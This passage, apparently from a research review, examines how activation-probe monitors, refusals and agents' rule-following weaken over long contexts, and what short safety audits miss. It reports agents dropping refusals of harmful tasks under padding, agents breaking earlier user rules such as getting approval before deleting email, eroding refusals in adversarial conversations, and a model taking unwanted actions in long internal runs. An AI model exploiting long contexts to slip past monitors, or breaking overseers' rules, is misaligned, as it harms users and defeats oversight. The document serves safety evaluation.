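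Anthropic has built a similar cascade to protect its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe with a 16-token window selects exchanges for a second stage, which averages the probe's score with the score of a small separate classifier. The full system uses a fortieth of the computation of a baseline that runs a larger classifier on every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

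### Why short benchmarks favour other rules

Someone who compared pooling rules only on short texts could easily choose one that fails on long ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. No text exceeded 4,000 tokens. Of the six rules they compared, the best were attention, the mean and an average weighted by the token scores. The maximum and a rolling window of 40 tokens did worse overall.

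That is almost the reverse of the ranking on long Gemini prompts, partly because the tasks differ. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text, so a rule that uses every token has an advantage, while an attack request can be obvious from one sentence. But McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of dilution even in short texts. The probe's score fell when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

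Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern on public datasets about ethics, news and truthfulness, where the training and test texts were alike. With Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983, slightly above the rolling-window version's 0.979. A developer could not tell from these figures that the ordinary probe misses most attacks in very long prompts.

Few studies test one fixed probe at several lengths. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) did so on a very small scale, with probes that estimate the range of numbers a model is likely to predict next. One probe was trained on inputs with lengths from 10 to 20, and another on lengths from 3 to 40. Outside the narrower range, both gave reasonably accurate estimates, but the first was slightly worse, especially far from its training lengths. Training on varied lengths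 therefore helps even when the lengths differ by only a factor of two or three, which is a far smaller change than going from a few thousand tokens to 900,000.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested changes in placement rather than length. Their monitors predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, changed a model's answer. The researchers attach small trained adjustments to the model after the conversation ends, instead of pooling scores, so the monitor can use the model's own attention to look back over the whole conversation.

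One monitor was trained on the original conversations and others on altered replays. One replay packed the whole exchange into a single user message, which changes every token's format position. Another added a system prompt at the start, which raises every later token's index. A third reworded the text. The original monitor's AUC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best monitor trained on a replay. On Qwen3-14B, for example, the original monitor's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.95 for the first two replays and 0.88 for the rewording.

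The information needed for the prediction was nearly as easy to read at the new placements. But each monitor was trained and tested on the same kind of replay, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor fitted at one placement works at another. The conversations had at most 4,096 or 6,144 tokens, depending on the task, and Oldfield and colleagues leave very long contexts to future work.

### How many long prompts a threshold needs

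A probe that ranks texts well can still fail when it has to use a fixed threshold. In one of Gao's tests, monitors read the activations of an AI agent that had just received a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow it. The mean-pooled monitor had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. For other monitors in the same test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

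Gao traces the excess false alarms to differences between the data used to set the threshold and the test data. Length was not the cause, but thresholds set on short prompts and used on long ones face the same problem in a more severe form. A developer can avoid it by setting a separate threshold on long harmless prompts, if there are enough of them. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, one needs at least

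m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With the 812 long harmless prompts in the Gemini test, the lowest rate one could certify is about 0.37%, and only for a probe that raised no false alarms on any of them. Certifying a rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses, would take about 6,000 prompts. At 900,000 tokens each, that is more than five billion tokens of harmless text.

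## Agents whose refusals change with context length, and what short audits miss

Like probes, a model's refusals are a safeguard against misuse, and they also change with context length, though not always in the same direction. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured this in agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program.

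### Harmful tasks with padding

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools that covers fraud, disinformation and six other categories of harm. A scorer rates each run from 0 to 1 by how much of the task the agent completed, for example whether it called the right tools in the right order. A language model judges whether the agent refused. The public test set has 44 tasks, each in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of each, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. All four models could do these tasks without padding, so a lower score on a longer input should be due to the length.

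They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding, either before the task description or directly after it. They used four kinds:

- *Random:* tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary.
- *Unrelated:* passages of fiction.
- *Related:* Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on subjects close to the task's category.
- *Multi-task:* descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them.

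The table shows how the models changed with random padding after the task.

| Model | Stated context length | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rise from about 5% to 40% | Falls to about a third | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fall from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Drops sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Falls to zero |
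| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fall slightly, then jump near the maximum length | Rises slightly, then returns to its first level | Falls by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stay very high | Low at first, then slightly lower | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

The paper gives two different figures for the fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals. According to the abstract, the refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the results section it halved, which would put it at about 40%. The cautious reading is that refusals at least halved.

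### Refusals and ability together

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without the score on the tasks. If a refused task scores zero, then

harm score = (1 − r) × s

where r is the refusal rate and s is the average score on the tasks the agent attempts. For GPT-4.1-nano, the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% multiplies the harm score by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. If the model's ability on harmful tasks halved, as its score on benign tasks did, that multiplies it by another 0.5. Together these give 0.32, which is close to the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues observed. On this estimate, the loss of ability contributed somewhat more than the extra refusals did. The estimate is rough, because a refused task can earn partial credit and models sometimes refuse benign tasks too.

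At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even benign tasks, so its falling refusal rate may be less dangerous than it sounds. The two changes may have the same cause, since a model that has lost track of a task cannot refuse it. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the additional refusals in other models come from something other than safety training. Reporting only that refusals rose or fell could therefore be misleading.

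A model would be most dangerous if it refused less on long inputs but kept its abilities. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks. Developers are working to make models more capable on long inputs, and each improvement removes some of the protection that came from models failing at harmful tasks in these tests.

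### What the padding changes

GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. The figures for random tokens therefore probably overstate how much ability the model would lose with ordinary documents as padding. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task. Padding after the task leaves the activations on the task description unchanged but puts up to 200,000 tokens between the description and the point where the model acts. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such distances in training, and that rotary encodings may work badly over them.

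Some refusals came after the agent had made at least one tool call. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total but became relatively more common for Grok 4 Fast as the context grew. A refusal at the last step still counts as a refusal, even though the agent may already have gathered the information for the harmful act.

The study covers only four models, all from 2025, and only the easiest tasks, which also had the lowest refusal rates. With 44 tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's rise from 5% to 40% means going from about two refusals to about 18, which is unlikely to be chance, but the comparisons between categories of harm depend on only five or six tasks per category. The researchers used the models through commercial services that may apply their own safety filters, so a change in refusals might reflect a filter instead of the model. Real agents also work with code and tool logs, which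 the padding did not include.

### A rule from earlier in the conversation

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to a safety rule when nobody is trying to make them break it. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. Many harmless turns later, the user asks it to resume the cleaning. The rule still applies, but it appears only earlier in the conversation.

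The researchers built 103 such scenarios and ran each in four conditions. The history was either short or long, and the user either did or did not restate the rule when resuming the task. The long histories had 6,000 to 6,176 tokens over 56 to 160 turns. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated |
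|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

This is the clearest evidence on how context length affects agents, because the task, the rule and the user's authority stay the same. For most of the models, a long history did little harm if the user repeated the rule, and omitting the reminder did little harm in a short history. The failures came from combining a long history with no reminder. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often broke the rule in long histories even after a reminder.

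The rule's effect on these agents is position-bound by the definition used for neurons and probes. The experiment doesn't show which sense of position matters (number of tokens, number of turns, or distance from the rule), because all three were greater in the long histories.

These histories were only 6,000 tokens long, far shorter than those at which Grok 4 Fast collapsed, so an agent can stop following a rule long before it loses the ability to do the task. When the user restated the rule, GPT-5.5 still completed 88.7% of the tasks safely in long histories.

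Restating the rule automatically also helps. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores each safety rule, adds it back to the prompt when a related task comes up, and checks proposed actions before they take effect. In long histories, it cut GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4% to zero. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding the rules back lowered the rate from 31.1% to 4.3%, checking actions lowered it to 2.1%, and doing both lowered it to 1.9%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that compressing an agent's history can have the opposite effect by dropping its safety rules, since a rule may seem irrelevant to the task until the agent breaks it.

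Length also matters even if the model doesn't change, because small risks add up over many actions, much as a probe's false alarms do over many tokens. Shen and colleagues prove that an agent with at least a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity has at least a 63% chance of doing so within 100 opportunities. A test of single actions could measure the 1% correctly and still give a poor idea of how often long runs go wrong.

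### Long conversations under pressure

Conversations can become less safe as they go on, but it is hard to show that length is the cause. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had each of three open-weight models talk to a second copy of itself, which played a user who persistently pursued a harmful goal. A classifier judged whether each answer was safe. For the two prompts they tested, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth answers and 15% to 44% of 51st answers.

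By the 51st answer, the model had faced 50 follow-up messages from a hostile user, and its context included its own earlier unsafe answers. Either could weaken its refusals even if context length had no effect. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful over time while the answers kept getting worse, so Salmani and Lewis think the conversation history matters. But a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. A useful control would be to make the same request after 50 turns of harmless conversation. Without that control, the result should be grouped with the reversal of the factuality direction, which was caused by what the assistant had already said.

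### What developers report

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it introduced a test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Neither of the two later posts gives the length of the conversations. The 2026 post also gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

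Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports child-safety results for both single requests and longer conversations. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations. This gap overstates the difference, because a conversation passes only if every answer in it is appropriate. If conversations had ten turns, a 98.3% chance of success at each turn would give 84%. The two tests also use different requests and grading rules. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The company lists sustaining such judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

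OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training to address this kept a model aligned for longer. It concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its runs are similar in kind and length to those in real use.

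### What lengths the tests cover

Published safety tests vary widely in length. LongSafety, an earlier benchmark, uses inputs of about 5,000 tokens. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. It breaks a harmful request into fragments, scatters them through the text and then asks a neutral question, so the model has to recognise a harmful goal that no single passage states.

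| Test | Longest input |
|---|---|
| LongSafety | About 5,000 tokens |
| Shen and colleagues | 6,176 tokens of history, up to 160 turns |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | 64,000 tokens |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | 200,000 tokens of padding, and 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano |
| Salmani and Lewis | 51 answers in one conversation |
| Conversation tests by Anthropic and OpenAI | Not stated |

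The models accept longer contexts than most of these tests use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a context window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, says developers have also tested most alignment methods on tasks that end fairly quickly. The review discusses two ideas for keeping an agent to its objective, but the literature it cites has no benchmark that measures whether either works over hours or days.

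### Why a short audit can miss long-context behaviour

These findings support an argument with three premises:

1. People use the model at lengths that the audit did not cover.
2. The model's behaviour, or the accuracy of the detectors that watch it, changes at those lengths.
3. The results on short inputs give no sign of the change.

If all three hold, a model can pass the audit and still fail in use.

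The gap between test lengths and context windows supports the claim about use, and OpenAI describes a case where tests fell short of actual use. But developers may run longer tests than they publish. The sources also don't show how much use involves long contexts, which determines how much the gap matters.

The evidence that behaviour changes with context length is stronger. Refusals and abilities changed in the padded AgentHarm tasks, agents broke unrepeated rules more often in long histories, and some probes missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts. The size and direction of these changes depend on the model, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction for length.

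Tests at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens could reveal a trend if failures rise gradually with context length, but they would miss an abrupt rise at longer lengths. Grok 4 Fast's scores dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. In Shen and colleagues' results, the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 broke an unrepeated rule rose from 0% in short histories to 9.7% in long ones, while Qwen-3.6's rate rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. An auditor with only the short results would have rated Kimi-K2.6 much safer, although the two were almost equally unsafe in long histories.

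By this argument, a short audit can't rule out a high failure rate on long inputs. The rate may still be low, and a model could also become more cautious as the context grows.

### Degradation and behaviour conditioned on length

An agent's refusals could change with context length for two reasons. One is unintended degradation, in which the model loses track of a rule, a request or the task itself. The other is behaviour conditioned on length, in which the model has learned to treat long inputs differently but can still behave as it does on short ones. Training could produce the second by accident, for example if nearly all the examples of refusals were short.

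Plenty of evidence points to degradation. Models in the AgentHarm study got worse at benign tasks as well as harmful ones, as we would expect from a general weakness. In Shen and colleagues' study, a reminder restored safe behaviour in most models, and OpenAI improved its model by training it to remember instructions. These findings are all consistent with a model failing to use information from far back in its context.

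None of these studies shows that a model has learned to use length as a cue for how to behave. This is possible in principle, since models represent both their position in a text and features of the conversation. The AgentHarm results don't rule it out, because such a cue could also produce a shift in refusals. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding episodes early in reinforcement learning, and episode length was one of two factors that strongly influenced how often this happened. But a longer episode has more text in which to mention a grader, so this is weak evidence that length changed how the model acted. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no instance of long-term strategic deception.

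A short audit would miss both kinds of behaviour, so long inputs are worth testing even if the rarer kind is absent. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because reminders and memory training address forgetting, but there is no reason to expect them to remove a learned dependence on length.

### How much a small share of long use can matter

If an auditor runs 3,000 independent short tests and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on short inputs is at most about 0.1%. This follows from the same formula that bounds a probe's false-alarm rate.

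Now suppose that 5% of real use involves long inputs, and the model fails on 10% of them. The overall rate is

0.95 × (short rate) + 0.05 × 0.10

which is at least 0.5% even if the model never fails on short inputs. In a million uses, that is 5,000 failures or more, whereas someone who applied the audit's figure to all use would expect at most about 1,000.

More short tests wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from the choice of inputs. With 30,000 short tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for short inputs would be 0.01%, but the overall rate would still be at least 0.5%. If the auditor had drawn the 3,000 tests at random from real use, about 150 would have been long and about 15 of those would have failed. The chance of seeing no failures at all would have been less than one in a million.

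Without long tests, the failure rate on long inputs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as far as the auditor knows. Given the short results, the overall failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5.1%, nearly all of it from long inputs, which make up the untested 5% of use.

### Is testing long inputs too expensive?

One reply is that auditors can't afford to repeat every test at full length. Hadeliya and colleagues cite their budget as the reason for testing few models, and they stopped testing GPT-5 on benign tasks at 10,000 tokens partly because of the cost. At the price that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, a single pass over the input for 3,000 tests of a million tokens each would cost about $24,000. The same number of 1,000-token tests would cost $24. Testing agents costs more because they write long outputs and reread their context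 at every step, although a 98% discount on cached input limits the cost of rereading. This is a serious obstacle for a small research group, but a much smaller one for a company that trains such models.

In the example, 29 long tests, rather than 3,000, would be enough to give an auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 149 long tests produced no failures, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate on long inputs is at most 2%. Combined with the short results, that would lower the highest plausible overall rate from about 5.1% to about 0.2%. The auditor could be only 90% confident that both limits hold, so a strict auditor would run somewhat more tests. Reading the 149 million tokens in those tests would cost about $1,200.

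In stratified sampling, the auditor divides real use into bands by context length, tests some inputs from each band, and weights each band's failure rate by its share of use. This allows more tests of rarely used but risky bands than a random sample would include. The method works only if the auditor knows those shares, which usually requires data from the developer, and if the tests in each band resemble real use at that length. A band covering everything above 10,000 tokens would be too broad if failures began at 100,000.

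Harmful requests are rare in real use, so random sampling by length alone won't find many. Padding known test cases fills this gap. The auditor already knows how the model handles the short version, so comparing it with the padded one isolates the effect of the added text. Suppose an auditor ran AgentHarm's 44 easiest harmful tasks and 44 benign ones with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens of padding, both before and after the task. That would be 704 runs with about 196 million tokens of padding, which would cost roughly $1,600 to read once at the same price. (The longest version would have to leave room for the task within the context window.)

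The auditor needs the benign tasks to tell an agent that resists harm from one that has stopped working. Code, tool logs and ordinary text would be better padding than random tokens, which are easy to generate but unlike real documents. To test whether an agent remembers a rule, the auditor has to put the padding between the rule and the later request. Neutral padding can't reproduce the pressure of a hostile user or the effect of earlier unsafe answers, so those need separate tests with whole conversations.

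Padding is also a poor substitute for a days-long agent run, where the agent's own actions create most of the context. For such runs, OpenAI turned failures from monitored internal use into new tests. It also replayed a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Replaying a known failure is faster than waiting for a new one. But the model doesn't always act the same way, so an auditor has to replay each case several times before taking a clean run as evidence that the problem is gone.
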